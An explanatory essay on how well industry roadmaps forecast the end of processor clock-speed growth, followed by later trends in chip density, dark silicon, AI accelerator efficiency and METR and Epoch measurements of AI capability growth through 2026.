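In 1995 Davari, Dennard and Shahidi published guidelines for shrinking transistors up to 2004. They explained why the threshold voltage could not keep falling in proportion and discussed tunnelling through the gate's insulation. They expected both problems to stay manageable until about 2004, which was close to what happened. Rabaey warned in his textbook *Digital Integrated Circuits*, also from 1995, that power was becoming the dominant concern in CMOS design. The switch from nMOS to CMOS had solved the previous heat problem, but he wrote that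 "this time there does not seem to be a new technology around the corner".

The industry's roadmap, which began in 1992 as an American project and later became the ITRS, included similar warnings. Its tables list what each future technology generation requires, and a red cell marks a requirement that nobody knows how to meet. Contributors used the name "Red Brick Wall" for the point where red cells become numerous. In the 1999 edition they warned that it could block further scaling by 2005, and in the 2001 edition they said this could happen as early as 2003.

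In *ITRS-2001 Overview*, Kahng (2002), who chaired the roadmap's design group, defined a red brick as a requirement with no known solution, or alternatively as something that requires billions of dollars in research and development. On the second definition, a red cell shows where companies need to spend money and doesn't imply that they will fail. Some of the spending worked, including on a new insulating material for transistor gates. Kahng's slides suggested that fast processors would get such a material in 2007 or later, and Intel introduced one in 2007.

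### Four editions of the clock forecast

Each edition of the roadmap forecasts the "on-chip local clock", the highest frequency at which signals can travel within a small part of the chip. The table compares these forecasts with the clock speeds of processors that companies sold, in gigahertz. Values marked "about" assume steady growth between the years in the roadmap's tables.

| Year | 1999 edition | 2001 edition | 2003 edition | 2007 edition | Processors sold |
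|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2001 | 1.8 | 1.7 | – | – | 2.1 |
| 2004 | 3.0 | 4.0 | 4.2 | – | 3.8 |
| 2007 | about 5.0 | 6.7 | 9.3 | 4.7 | 3.0 |
| 2014 | 13.5 | about 22 | about 28 | 7.9 | 4.4 |
| Last year covered | 13.5 (2014) | 28.8 (2016) | 53.2 (2018) | 14.3 (2022) | – |

The 1999 roadmap's figures come from *Overall Roadmap Technology Characteristics*, a 2000 update of the summary tables that reprints them. The figure for processors sold in 2001 comes from Robertson (2001), *Processor technology pace may slightly accelerate in 2001 technology roadmap*, and the figures for later years are for Intel's desktop processors. Robertson wrote that chip makers were just reaching the 2.1 gigahertz that the 1999 roadmap forecast for 2001. The published table lists that speed for 2002, so they were about a year ahead of schedule.

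The 2001 edition's clock speed forecast was only 5% too high for 2004. Its forecast for 2007 was more than twice the Core 2 Duo's clock speed, and its forecast for 2014 was five times too high. The 2007 forecast was closer to the speed of IBM's Power6, which reached 4.7 gigahertz, but was still 43% too high.

The next edition, ITRS's *Overall Roadmap Technology Characteristics* (2003), made the forecast worse by raising the figure for 2007 by 38%, to 9.3 gigahertz, a year before Intel cancelled Tejas. Much of the increase probably came from a change in assumptions about processor design. The 2001 edition assumed that a clock cycle would last at least 16 gate delays, while later editions assumed 12, which allows a clock a third faster with the same transistors.

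The 2005 edition of the ITRS roadmap forecast that clock frequency would grow as fast as transistor speed, by about 17% a year. ITRS's *Executive Summary* (2007) reports that the design group cut this to about 8%, citing the recent slowdown and a limit of 200 watts per chip. At 17% a year, the clock would have risen from 4.7 gigahertz in 2007 to about 50 by 2022, compared with 14.3 in the new table. Even the lower forecast was 80% too high for 2014. The 2011 edition seems to have cut the growth rate again, to 4%, although contributors had also changed how they measured frequency.

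One row of the 1999 table, the clock speed for signals that cross the whole chip, came much closer. It forecast only 3.6 gigahertz for 2014, compared with the 4.4 that Intel was selling. The forecast was low because signals take longer to travel along long wires, not because of heat. The same row gave 1.9 gigahertz for 2004, half the real figure. Designers were by then giving long-distance signals several clock cycles to arrive, and in 2001 the contributors dropped wire delay from their clock model.

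### A slowdown for a different reason

The 2001 edition forecast a slowdown. Clock frequency had been doubling about every two years. The new table projected a doubling time of 2.4 years from 2001 to 2004, and a little over four years after that. Kahng summarised the change as "No more doubling of clock frequency at each node", where a node is a technology generation.

This slowdown came from a limit on how few gate delays a clock cycle could contain. The processor chapter of the 2001 ITRS gives three reasons for the limit: clock pulses need a minimum spacing, longer pipelines add overhead, and a processor needs about 14 to 16 gate delays for basic steps such as adding two 64-bit numbers or fetching data from its nearest cache, a small, fast memory on the chip. The roadmap therefore held the cycle at 16 gate delays from the 90-nanometre generation on, so clock frequency could rise only as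 fast as transistor speed.

The roadmaps correctly forecast that cycles, measured in gate delays, would stop getting shorter, but their forecasts relied on faster transistors continuing to raise clock speeds. This required the supply voltage to keep falling. *2001 Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors* (Allan, Edenfeld and colleagues, 2002) lists a supply of 1.1 volts for fast processors in 2001, 0.7 in 2007 and 0.4 in 2016. Kahng's slides give the corresponding threshold voltages and leakage currents.

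| Year | Supply voltage | Threshold voltage | Leakage per micrometre of transistor width |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2001 | 1.1 volts | 190 millivolts | 0.01 microamperes |
| 2004 | 1.0 volts | 120 millivolts | 0.1 microamperes |
| 2007 | 0.7 volts | 50 millivolts | 1 microampere |
| 2016 | 0.4 volts | 3 millivolts | 10 microamperes |

So the roadmap openly included a thousandfold rise in leakage. A chip with 100 million switched-off transistors, each 1 micrometre wide, would leak 100 amperes at the 2007 values, which is 70 watts at 0.7 volts. At the 2016 values it would lose 400 watts to leakage alone, but the same roadmap allowed only 288 watts for a whole processor. (Real leakage would be lower, because the contributors expected designers to use the fastest transistors only where they needed them and to turn off idle parts of the chip.)

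The 2001 edition also warned that if designers kept using existing techniques, processors' total power would exceed the limit of their packages more than 20-fold by 2016. Allan and colleagues put the excess at more than 25-fold.

Allan and colleagues also explain why the same roadmap contained both the clock forecast and the power warning. Its contributors had treated past clock trends as requirements for future transistors. Meeting those requirements took very fast transistors, which had thin insulation and high leakage. The contributors thus took the clock forecast as given, calculated that chips would use too much power, and left that problem to chip designers. In 2007 the design group adjusted the clock forecast to fit the power limit, but the group responsible for transistors kept its target of 17% a year.

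### Muehlhauser's case for causal models

Luke Muehlhauser, then head of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that studies the risks of advanced AI, used clock speed to compare two forecasting methods in his 2013 essay *Model Combination and Adjustment*. A forecaster taking the "outside view" ignores how something works and assumes that it will behave like similar cases. Processor speed had grown for decades through several changes of technology, so on this view it would probably keep growing through the next one. The "inside view" involves reasoning from causes, in this case that the energy used per computation was falling more slowly than the number of computations per second was rising, so heat would become a serious obstacle around 2005.

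The growth broke down in about 2004, and Muehlhauser cited the National Research Council for the reasons. He recommended an inside view, which models the causes, when those causes are well understood and few other cases are similar, as with processor speed. He said an outside view works best when many cases have similar causes, as with the time it takes to write a textbook. For harder questions, he suggested combining several outside views and then adjusting the result for any causes the forecaster understands.

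A reader objected that this sounded like hindsight bias. Whatever happens, some expert will probably have predicted it, so one correct prediction is weak evidence for the method. The reader would count the case as a success only if nearly all the experts who reasoned from causes had predicted the breakdown and had not wrongly predicted it before.

The roadmaps do badly on both conditions. Their contributors understood the causes better than almost anyone, but still forecast clock speeds of 6.7 gigahertz and then 9.3. Several editions had also predicted that technology generations would slow to one every three years again, but new generations kept arriving every two years. Kahng's slides repeat the three-year forecast for memory chips and add, "so we have said before".

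Clock speed shows that a causal forecast can look worse than a trend line for years and still be much more accurate in the long run. Extending Intel's two-year doubling from 1998 gives almost the right frequency for 2004, while the 1999 roadmap, which forecast slower growth, was about a fifth too low. Someone comparing the two methods in 2004 would therefore have preferred the trend line. For 2014, however, the trend line is 26 times too high, while the roadmap is only three times too high.

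### Nickel's search for a prediction

Muehlhauser replied to the objection by pointing to the roadmaps, the industry's standard forecasts, and asked the researcher Sebastian Nickel to look into them. Nickel found that engineers had anticipated the main kinds of leakage well in advance and had predicted quite accurately when they would arise. The roadmaps and other publications contained warnings that scaling might hit a wall between 2003 and 2005, but Nickel had seen "no examples of anybody predicting that it would".

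The roadmap's clock tables puzzled Nickel. The 2001 edition gave three reasons why frequency could not keep doubling with each generation, and the 2003 and 2005 editions gave four, but contributors did not add a chip's maximum power to the list until 2007. He thought the earlier omission looked like a strange oversight.

The contributors knew that power limited the clock, but until 2007 they didn't use that limit to calculate the frequencies in their table. The 2001 edition warns, in a paragraph on power management directly after the three reasons, that affordable packages could not keep supporting such high voltages and frequencies. The 2007 edition repeats an earlier reason, that cooling limits discourage very deep pipelines.

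Nickel's search was also incomplete, because Muehlhauser paused the project and Nickel could not get the 1994, 1997 and 1999 editions. He may have missed an explicit prediction, but the 1999 clock figures support his conclusion, since they rise to 13.5 gigahertz without a plateau.

People who worked in computing at the time remember different expectations. One software developer who commented on the essay recalled that colleagues thought clocks would obviously stop below 10 gigahertz, because light travels only 15 centimetres in one cycle at 2 gigahertz. Another commenter remembered that IBM had planned for at least 5 gigahertz and that the trade press talked of 10 or 20. The speed-of-light argument gives roughly the right number, but it doesn't explain the plateau, since designers can let a signal take several cycles to cross a chip.

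### Targets and predictions

The clock tables may have been goals rather than predictions. Allan and colleagues describe the roadmap as a consensus on what research the industry needs, written "in the spirit of a challenge". Its starting question was what companies would have to develop to keep following Moore's law. In the 2003 edition, contributors noted that companies often treated the figures as targets to beat, which quickly made parts of the roadmap obsolete. That fits the 1999 edition, whose forecasts for 2001 and 2004 were too low. According to Semiconductor Digest's *2007 International Technology Roadmap* (2008), performance and leakage targets still determined the transistor projections in the 2007 edition.

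A target can be sensible even if it will probably not be met. If reaching a certain clock speed would earn a company ten times what the attempt costs, the attempt is worthwhile when the chance of success is above 10%. A company with a 20% chance should therefore try, even though it will probably fail. This makes a published target weak evidence of how likely its supporters think success is.

Nickel asked several people in the industry whether the 2007 revisions meant that the industry had failed to predict the breakdown or had finally given up on ambitious targets. Only Dennard addressed the question. He said he could not comment on "wishful thinking vs hard facts", and added, "Predicting the future is difficult. Betting against Moore's Law was often a losing game." He thought Texas Instruments had quit much too early. Nickel took this to mean that the best bet depends on the payoffs as well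 as the probabilities.

But calling the figures targets doesn't fully excuse them. Kahng listed "'Requirement' vs. 'Prediction'" among the tensions within the roadmap, which suggests that contributors wanted it to be both. Suppliers needed to know what equipment their customers would buy, and Robertson reported the figures as a schedule. The 2007 revision also cited the recent slowdown in clock frequency, which is a good reason to change a prediction but doesn't by itself require lowering a target.

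### What a forecaster could have worked out in 2001

A rough calculation shows how useful the power warning would have been to a forecaster in 2001. Suppose the forecaster accepted the 25-fold excess for 2016 and assumed that designers would remove it only by slowing the clock. Because switching power is proportional to frequency, the forecast would fall from 28.8 gigahertz to about 1.2, less than processors already reached in 2001. In 2014, Intel was selling a processor that ran at up to 4.4 gigahertz, nearly four times the pessimistic figure and less than a sixth of the roadmap's.

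From the limit, this forecaster could infer that the clock, the voltage or the design of processors had to depart from its trend. How far the clock would fall behind depended on how much power engineers could save in other ways, which nobody could work out from the physics of leakage. The switch to CMOS had cut power about tenfold in the 1980s. Another saving of that size would have left only a 2.5-fold excess, and the same calculation would have given a clock speed of 11.5 gigahertz.

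The contributors were better at predicting how designers would respond. In the 2001 edition, they expected processors to have several cores from the 130-nanometre generation on, and the number to double each generation. They noted that two cores at half the frequency and half the voltage could do the same work as one core for a quarter of the switching power (2 × ½ × ¼). Intel announced its first dual-core desktop processors in 2005, one generation later than the contributors had expected.

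## 2007 to 2026: what kept improving in chips and what slowed

After clock speed levelled off, transistor density kept rising, but improvements in speed, cost and energy efficiency slowed or had to come from other sources.

### Denser chips, little change in voltage

The number of transistors on Intel's desktop processors doubled every 2.9 years between 2004 and 2014. William Dally, chief scientist at the chip designer Nvidia, compared manufacturing processes over a later period in a lecture for the *NUS120 Distinguished Speaker Series* (2026). Nvidia made its 2012 chips on a "28-nanometre" process and its 2024 Blackwell chips on a "4-nanometre" one. The spacing of the wires fell slightly less than threefold between the two, rather than the sevenfold their names suggest. Density therefore rose about ninefold in 12 years, doubling every 3.8 years.

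The latest step is smaller still. TSMC, which makes Nvidia's most advanced chips, began volume production of a 2-nanometre process in late 2025. It advertises a density gain of about 15% over its 3-nanometre process, whereas a classic technology generation brought almost 100%.

Four techniques kept density rising. The first was the new gate insulation of 2007. A gate controls the channel through its capacitance, which is proportional to the insulator's permittivity (roughly, how much charge it helps to store) divided by its thickness. Hafnium compounds have several times the permittivity of silicon dioxide, so the layer can be several times thicker and control the channel equally well. The thicker layer greatly reduces tunnelling through the gate, but the new insulation left the other kind of leakage, from source to drain, almost unchanged.

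Three-dimensional transistors, which Intel introduced around 2012, also reduced that leakage. The channel is a thin upright fin with the gate on three sides, which lowers α in the leakage formula from about 1.3 toward its ideal value of 1. Leakage depends on the threshold voltage divided by α, so even reaching that ideal would let chip makers lower the threshold by only 23% without increasing leakage. They can make this reduction only once, and the newest transistors, which have gates on all sides of the channel, are approaching the same limit.

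The third technique was printing with extreme ultraviolet light, which has a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres. For years manufacturers had used 193-nanometre light and exposed the finest layers several times. Extreme ultraviolet light can print many of these layers in one exposure, but the machines are extremely expensive, and finer printing does not lower the voltage.

Finally, manufacturers began putting several pieces of silicon into one package, side by side or in stacks. This adds transistors without shrinking them, but each piece also adds cost and heat. According to the magazine Asterisk, stacked memory cost about $120 per gigabyte when ordinary memory cost $3, and heat made it hard to go beyond 12 layers.

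None of this made the energy per operation fall as fast as it once had. Dally estimates that better manufacturing raised performance per watt only threefold between 28 and 4 nanometres. Switching energy depends on capacitance times voltage squared (E = C × V²), so a threefold shrink at a fixed voltage gives about that gain by dividing the capacitance by three. If voltage had also fallen threefold, as Dennard's rules require, switching energy would have fallen 27-fold. At the actual rate, manufacturing improvements alone take 7.6 years to halve the energy of an operation.

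This helps explain why Christian Jacobi, an IBM fellow, called Moore's law and Dennard scaling "essentially over" in Semiconductor Engineering's *Chip Design Shifts As Fundamental Laws Run Out Of Steam*, even though new chips still had more transistors than old ones.

Estimates of cost per transistor differ. According to figures from the consultancy International Business Strategies, reported in Asterisk, the cost stopped falling in 2011 and then rose, until a 3-nanometre transistor cost as much as one from about 2005. Mack's figures in IEEE Spectrum show the cost falling 17.5% a year over the decade to 2015. Both can be right only if the cost fell by about 27% a year until 2011, faster than transistors were shrinking. That seems unlikely, since Mack also found that silicon was getting more expensive per unit of area. It is therefore uncertain when costs stopped falling, but in both sets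 of figures cost improved more slowly than density.

Growth in single-core speed slowed in stages from over 50% a year. According to a graph by the computer architects John Hennessy and David Patterson, discussed by the software company Cadence, it fell to 23% a year from 2003 to 2011, 12% until 2015 and 3.5% until 2018. At these rates, the doubling time lengthened from 1.7 years to 3.3, then 6, then 20. The last rate is the least reliable because it covers only three years.

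### Dark silicon

With voltage and clock speed fixed, each generation of a chip with the same area needs 1.4 times as much power as the last. If the old chip was already at its power limit, only 71% of the new one can run at once, and only 51% of the one after that. The rest is dark silicon, which Hadi Esmaeilzadeh defines in MIRI's *Hadi Esmaeilzadeh on Dark Silicon* (2013) as the fraction of a chip that has to be off at all times because of power constraints.

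Esmaeilzadeh, Blem and colleagues (2011), in *Dark Silicon and the End of Multicore Scaling*, forecast how large this fraction would become. They combined three models:

- The first projected frequency, voltage and capacitance from the 45-nanometre generation to the 8-nanometre one. They ran it with the ITRS roadmap's figures and again with a more cautious forecast by Shekhar Borkar.
- The second used data on 152 real processors to estimate the least power and area that a core of a given speed needs.
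- The third calculated how fast a chip with many such cores would run 12 parallel programs, allowing for sequential work, caches and memory.

A computer search then found the best design for each program. The cores could use at most 125 watts and 111 square millimetres, the same limits as a four-core Intel chip made at 45 nanometres.

One of their examples is a core from Intel's Core 2 Duo T9900. At 45 nanometres, the core takes up 22.3 square millimetres and uses 15.6 watts. The chip has room for about five of these cores and enough power for eight, so every core that fits can run. On the roadmap's figures, the same core at 8 nanometres would take up 0.71 square millimetres and use 1.88 watts. The chip would then have room for 156 cores but enough power for only 67, so 57% of its area would stay dark.

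Across all the programs, the researchers forecast that 21% of the area would be dark at 22 nanometres and more than half at 8.

| | ITRS roadmap | Borkar's forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Year of the 8-nanometre generation | 2024 | 2018 |
| Supply voltage, relative to 45 nanometres | 0.62 | 0.84 |
| Clock frequency, relative to 45 nanometres | 3.85 | 1.34 |
| Average speed-up on the 12 programs | 7.9 times | 3.7 times |
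| Speed-up per year | 16% | 14% |

Doubling performance in each of the five generations would have made it 32 times as high. (The paper's "24-fold gap" is 32 minus 7.9. As a ratio, the shortfall is about fourfold.)

Power was only part of the cause. Even when the researchers raised the power budget to 500 watts, eight of the 12 programs ran no more than ten times as fast, because they had too little parallel work. By contrast, for ray tracing, a graphics task that splits into many independent pieces, the modeled chip had 4,864 cores and left only 8% of its area dark.

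The roadmap's clock figures were again too high. ITRS contributors expected 22-nanometre chips to use three-dimensional transistors and run at 2.4 times the clock frequency of 45-nanometre chips. Borkar expected 1.2 times. Intel's 22-nanometre processor of 2014 reached at most 4.4 gigahertz, about 1.4 times the 3.2 gigahertz of the study's baseline chip.

Esmaeilzadeh and colleagues also warned that extra transistors might become so useless that within three to five years nobody would pay to develop new processes. Moore's law could then end before manufacturing reached its limits. That didn't happen, because designers found other uses for the transistors. *Dark Silicon is Sub-Optimal and Avoidable* (Bin Sohail, Thottethodi and Vijaykumar, 2011) had disputed the premise that cores need to stay off, since a designer can instead run more cores at a lower speed.

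Another option was to fill the area with circuits that each do one job well and stay off the rest of the time. *Dark Memory and Accelerator-Rich System Optimization in the Dark Silicon Era* (Pedram, Richardson and colleagues, 2016) puts the gain in energy efficiency at 10 to 1,000 times for some applications. Memory limits how many applications can benefit. If half of a program's energy goes into moving data to and from memory, even a circuit that does the arithmetic using no energy only halves the total.

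### Where a 5,000-fold gain came from

Neural networks suit such circuits well. They mostly multiply large matrices, which takes huge numbers of independent multiplications and additions, so AI resembles ray tracing more than it resembles the 12 programs. Nvidia added circuits for multiplying matrices to its graphics processing units (GPUs), which already had many small parallel cores.

In 2012 one of these GPUs could perform about 4 trillion operations per second. Twelve years later, Dally says, the figure was 5,000 times as high. On average it doubled in just under a year, about as fast as component counts did before 1975. Little of the growth came from clock frequency, which rose from about 1.5 gigahertz in Nvidia's P100 of 2016 to around 2 in Blackwell.

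Dally splits the gain into factors that multiply together, much as Moore did in 1975. The lecture gives no number for complex instructions, but dividing the total gain by the other factors leaves about 13, close to the 12.5 in Dally's (2023) slides, *Hardware for Deep Learning*.

| Contributing factor | Growth in 12 years | Doublings | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Numbers with fewer bits | 32 times | 5.0 | 2.4 years |
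| Complex instructions | about 13 times | 3.7 | 3.2 years |
| Manufacturing process | 3 times | 1.6 | 7.6 years |
| Skipping zeros | 2 times | 1.0 | 12 years |
| Two pieces of silicon per GPU | 2 times | 1.0 | 12 years |
| All together | about 5,000 times | 12.3 | 1.0 year |

Multiplying numbers with fewer bits takes less energy because the circuit combines every bit of one number with every bit of the other. Halving the number of bits therefore cuts the work to about a quarter. Nvidia's chips went from 32 bits per number to 16, then 8, then 4. Using fewer bits causes larger rounding errors, but neural networks tolerate them surprisingly well.

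Complex instructions save energy by spreading the overhead of each instruction over more arithmetic. By the figures in Dally's slides, which are for a 45-nanometre process, fetching and decoding an instruction and fetching its inputs takes about 30 picojoules (trillionths of a joule). A 16-bit multiplication and addition together take only 1.5, so each of the two operations uses almost 16 picojoules in total. In 2017 Nvidia introduced an instruction that multiplies two small matrices, which takes 128 operations. The arithmetic uses 110 picojoules and the overhead is still 30, so the total per operation falls to 1.1 picojoules, a 14-fold saving.

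Programmers set two of every four weights (the numbers a network learns in training) to zero and retrain the network to make up for the loss, so the chip can skip those multiplications. The last factor comes from using two pieces of silicon, which Dally calls cheating "a little bit", since a buyer gets two chips under one name.

This breakdown is an Nvidia executive's estimate, not a measurement, and it leaves out power, which also rose. Earlier slides by Dally, hosted by the ACM, a computing society, list Nvidia's A100 at 400 watts. Its successor, the H100, uses 700 watts.

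| | A100 (2020) | H100 (2022) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit operations per second | 312 trillion | about 1,000 trillion | 3.2 |
| Power | 400 watts | 700 watts | 1.75 |
| Memory bandwidth | 2 terabytes per second | 3.4 terabytes per second | 1.7 |

Performance per watt rose 1.8-fold, and the extra power accounts for almost half of the performance gain on a logarithmic scale. Nvidia rates Blackwell at 1,000 watts or more, far above the old air-cooling limit of about 130 watts, and the largest AI systems now use liquid cooling. AI chipmakers thus got around part of the old power limit by paying for cooling and electricity that desktop buyers would not have accepted.

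Even so, the leading AI chips became about 40% more energy-efficient each year, doubling their efficiency every 2.1 years, according to Rahman's *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* (2024). Of that annual gain, the manufacturing process contributes only about 10% a year. By comparison, Jonathan Koomey found that computers in general doubled their computations per kilowatt-hour every 1.6 years between 1946 and 2009.

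Memory bandwidth has improved much more slowly than arithmetic speed. Asterisk reports that peak memory bandwidth rose 30-fold in 20 years while arithmetic speed rose 90,000-fold, which gives doubling times of 4.1 and 1.2 years. When a language model writes text for one user, the chip has to read every weight to produce each token (a word or part of one), and it uses each weight for only one multiplication and one addition. At 16 bits per weight, an H100 can read 1.7 trillion weights a second, enough for 3.4 trillion operations a second, or about 0.3% of its peak. Serving many users together lets the chip use each weight many times per read, but each user then waits longer for a reply.

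### Substitutes and one-off gains

The optimistic reading of these substitutions is that computing as a whole can keep improving exponentially even when no single technology does. When one technology reaches diminishing returns, companies move to another, whether in chips, whole systems or software. Chipmakers, for example, turned from raising clock speeds to adding cores, and then from general-purpose cores to matrix circuits.

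Memory offers some support for this view. Asterisk calculated that if bandwidth stayed on its old trend and limited training, the computation used to train the largest models could grow no more than threefold by 2030. It has instead been growing fivefold a year, according to *Trends in AI*, a dashboard by the research organisation Epoch AI. More recently, Epoch's *AI chips* page reported that the world's capacity for running AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while its capacity for 8-bit arithmetic grew 2.6-fold. Epoch's measure of agent capacity includes memory and communication between chips, so chip makers seem to have been improving the parts that were limiting performance.

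On a pessimistic reading, many substitutes work only once, like the switch from nMOS to CMOS. Complex instructions are the clearest case. They supplied 3.7 doublings, but Dally puts the remaining instruction overhead at about 11%, so removing all of it would raise efficiency by little more than a tenth.

Reductions in precision are also nearing a limit. Nvidia went from 32 bits to 4 in three halvings, and two more would reach a single bit, which can represent only two values. The gains already look smaller. Dally's 2023 slides put the total gain from number formats at a factor of 16 by the time chips used 8 bits, and the later lecture puts it at 32 with 4 bits. The last halving therefore improved performance by a factor of about two, compared with four for each of the others.

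Four-bit numbers also needed extra techniques to be usable. A 4-bit format can represent only 16 values, so Nvidia's version gives every 16 numbers a shared 8-bit scale factor, which means each number takes up 4.5 bits. Software also chooses a range that fits most of the numbers and clips the few extreme ones. With careful clipping, 4-bit numbers come close to the accuracy of 6-bit ones.

Reducing the energy used by arithmetic also helps less as arithmetic becomes a smaller part of the total. In an Nvidia research chip, arithmetic takes 47% of the energy, and most of the rest goes into moving data. The energy used to move data falls only in proportion to the number of bits. If halving the bits cuts the energy for arithmetic to a quarter and for everything else to a half, the chip becomes 2.6 times as efficient instead of four times.

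Dally thinks there is still room for "a bunch of doublings" below 4 bits, though he expects the next step to be harder than the first ones. He mentions coding methods that store a value in less than one bit on average. He knows Nvidia's plans but also has an interest in sounding confident about them.

Growth would slow if precision stopped falling. Without the 32-fold gain from lower precision, Dally's total drops to 156-fold growth in 12 years, or a doubling every 20 months. Independent data in Rahman's *The computational performance of machine learning hardware has doubled every 2.3 years* show a slower rate. At a constant 16 bits, performance rose 36% a year, doubling every 2.3 years. That figure excludes gains from new formats and the extra gains from matrix circuits, so it probably understates what chips can do at fixed precision.

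Price data support the same conclusion. To compare chips that use different number formats, Epoch AI multiplies operations per second by the number of bits in each number. The A100 gets the same score whether it performs 312 trillion operations per second at 16 bits, 624 trillion at 8 or 1,248 trillion at 4. On this measure, the performance that buyers got per dollar rose 49% a year from 2023 to 2025 (90% confidence interval 36 to 66%), doubling every 1.7 years.

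The rate is almost identical over a longer period. Nvidia's GB300 of 2025 costs 5.5 times as much as the P100 did in 2016, after inflation, but has about 200 times the performance. Its performance per dollar is therefore 37 times as high, a doubling every 1.7 years.

Falling precision is therefore a one-off gain, but AI chips were improving quickly without it. The adjustment is imperfect because a designer can favour one format. The GB300 is about 50% faster than the GB200 at 4 bits but hardly faster at 8 bits, which raises its score. Prices also depend on profit margins, so a price war would improve performance per dollar without any change in the chips. Google's best-value chip offers about 2.6 times as much performance per dollar as the average purchase, partly because Google pays roughly what its chips cost to make, while Nvidia's customers also pay Nvidia's margin.

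Three years is also a short record for performance per dollar, which moves in jumps. It grew only 6% a year from 2023 to mid-2024, then roughly doubled in a year as buyers switched to Blackwell. Someone who measured it in mid-2024 could easily have concluded that progress had almost stopped.

Moore's 1975 method gives a rough lower estimate of future growth. If number formats, complex instructions and skipped zeros all stopped contributing, the two remaining factors in Dally's list would give sixfold growth in 12 years, a doubling every 4.6 years. Like Moore's calculation, this assumes that no new source of improvement appears.

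Future chips could save energy by running at a lower supply voltage. Dally's slides describe an experimental Nvidia chip that runs at 0.46 to 1.05 volts. Going from the highest voltage to the lowest cuts switching energy about fivefold but slows the clock from 1,760 megahertz to 152, so the same throughput takes almost 12 times as much silicon. Neural networks have enough parallel work to keep that much silicon busy. Whether anyone would pay for the extra silicon depends on the cost per transistor, which has stopped falling if the figures in Asterisk are right.

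## 2019 to 2026: how fast AI is measured to improve, and how good the evidence is

Faster chips are only one input to AI, and AI ability is harder to measure than chips because it has no natural unit like the components Moore counted. Researchers have had to build scales for it. On the two best-known scales, AI has been improving faster since about 2024. By contrast, growth in component counts and clock frequency eventually slowed.

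### Measuring tasks in human working time

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, measures a model's ability by its time horizon. This is the time a skilled person needs for tasks that the model completes half the time. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced the measure with 170 tasks, mostly in programming, machine learning and cybersecurity. One of the shortest is to pick which of four files is most likely to contain a password. A nine-minute task is to fix the input files of a molecular simulation, and an eight-hour one is to make a program that tests trading strategies run 30 times as fast. The longest take people about 30 hours. Software scores all the answers.

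METR pays professionals with about five years of experience to attempt the tasks. It usually defines a task's length as the geometric mean of the successful attempts' times, according to its tracker, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. The 2025 study used more than 800 attempts totaling 2,529 hours.

Each model then attempts every task several times, and METR fits a curve to its successes. If a task takes people a time t and the model's horizon is h, the model's probability of success is

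p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β),

where β describes how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, p is 50%. Kwa and colleagues found that models' 80% horizons were about five times shorter than their 50% horizons, which corresponds to a β of about 0.86. A model with a one-hour horizon would then complete 80% of 12-minute tasks and 23% of four-hour tasks.

Finally, METR gets the doubling time by plotting the logarithm of each leading model's horizon against its release date and drawing a straight line through the points, much as Moore did.

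### Three doubling times

Kwa and colleagues found a doubling time of about seven months for 2019 to 2025. In January 2026, METR (2026) expanded the task set to 228 tasks and re-estimated 14 models. The table shows how the doubling time depends on the models included, with confidence intervals where METR gives them. The last column uses the newer task set.

| Models released | 170 tasks | 228 tasks | Growth per year |
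|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 to 2025 | 196 days (162–223) | 196 days | 3.6 times |
| Since 2023 | 165 days (129–211) | 131 days (107–161) | 6.9 times |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days | 17 times |

Even the slowest of these rates is nearly twice as fast as Moore's annual doubling. Each longer period includes the shorter ones, so the three rates are not successive.

Forecasts depend heavily on the period used to measure the doubling time. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, had a horizon of 320 minutes. Reaching one working month, or 167 hours, would take five more doublings. That would happen by mid-2028 with a doubling time of 196 days, by September 2027 with 131 days, and by February 2027 with 89 days.

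The choice of tasks matters less, but it still affects the result. The new set cut the estimated doubling time since 2023 by a fifth, because the estimates for two versions of OpenAI's GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57% while the estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%. METR thinks the new tasks have a slightly different mix of difficulties.

Errors in the human times have little effect on the doubling time if they affect all tasks alike, because they shift every horizon by the same factor and leave the slope of the trend unchanged. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, tested this by adding the uncertainty in human times to METR's analysis. A plausible systematic error could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. The possibility that METR gave the harder tasks to better professionals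 remained untested. If it did, long tasks would look shorter than they are, which could also change the slope.

### Where the scale runs out

In January 2026, Cotra forecast that the longest horizon would be about 24 hours by the end of the year, as she recounts in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026). Weeks later, METR estimated that Claude Opus 4.6 had already reached 12 hours. But the 95% confidence interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, a range of 3.6 doublings. That is almost a year of progress at the fastest of METR's rates and two years at the slowest.

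The interval is so wide because METR can only locate a model's 50% point if the model fails enough tasks, and Opus 4.6 completed most of the tasks in the set. Only 31 of the tasks take people eight hours or more. METR had measured human times for just five of those, and the rest are estimates.

On 3 March 2026, METR corrected a statistical mistake that had affected its measurements. Its January estimates predate the correction. In May it added Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its tracker and warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable, so the scale no longer distinguished between the best models.

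*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presents the new version METR released in November 2026. It includes much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Some abilities were still growing exponentially, but models did worse on tasks that required judgment. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff considered none of the evaluations useful.

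### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The other scale is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines results from many benchmarks, or standard sets of test questions, into one score. Epoch AI produces the index, and its unit is arbitrary. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores about 130 points and GPT-5 about 150. Zero has no meaning on this scale, so progress can be measured in points per year but not as a doubling time.

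Epoch AI finds that the index has risen 14 points a year since late 2024. The Russian technology site iXBT reports in *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) that OpenAI's internal version has risen 16.4 points a year since August 2025. The technology writer Ramez Naam notes in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that about five points have corresponded to one doubling of METR's 80% horizon. At that ratio, 14 points a year is a doubling every 130 days, and 16.4 is one every 111. The first figure is almost identical to METR's 131 days since 2023, but it is hardly independent support, because the ratio comes from models that METR measured.

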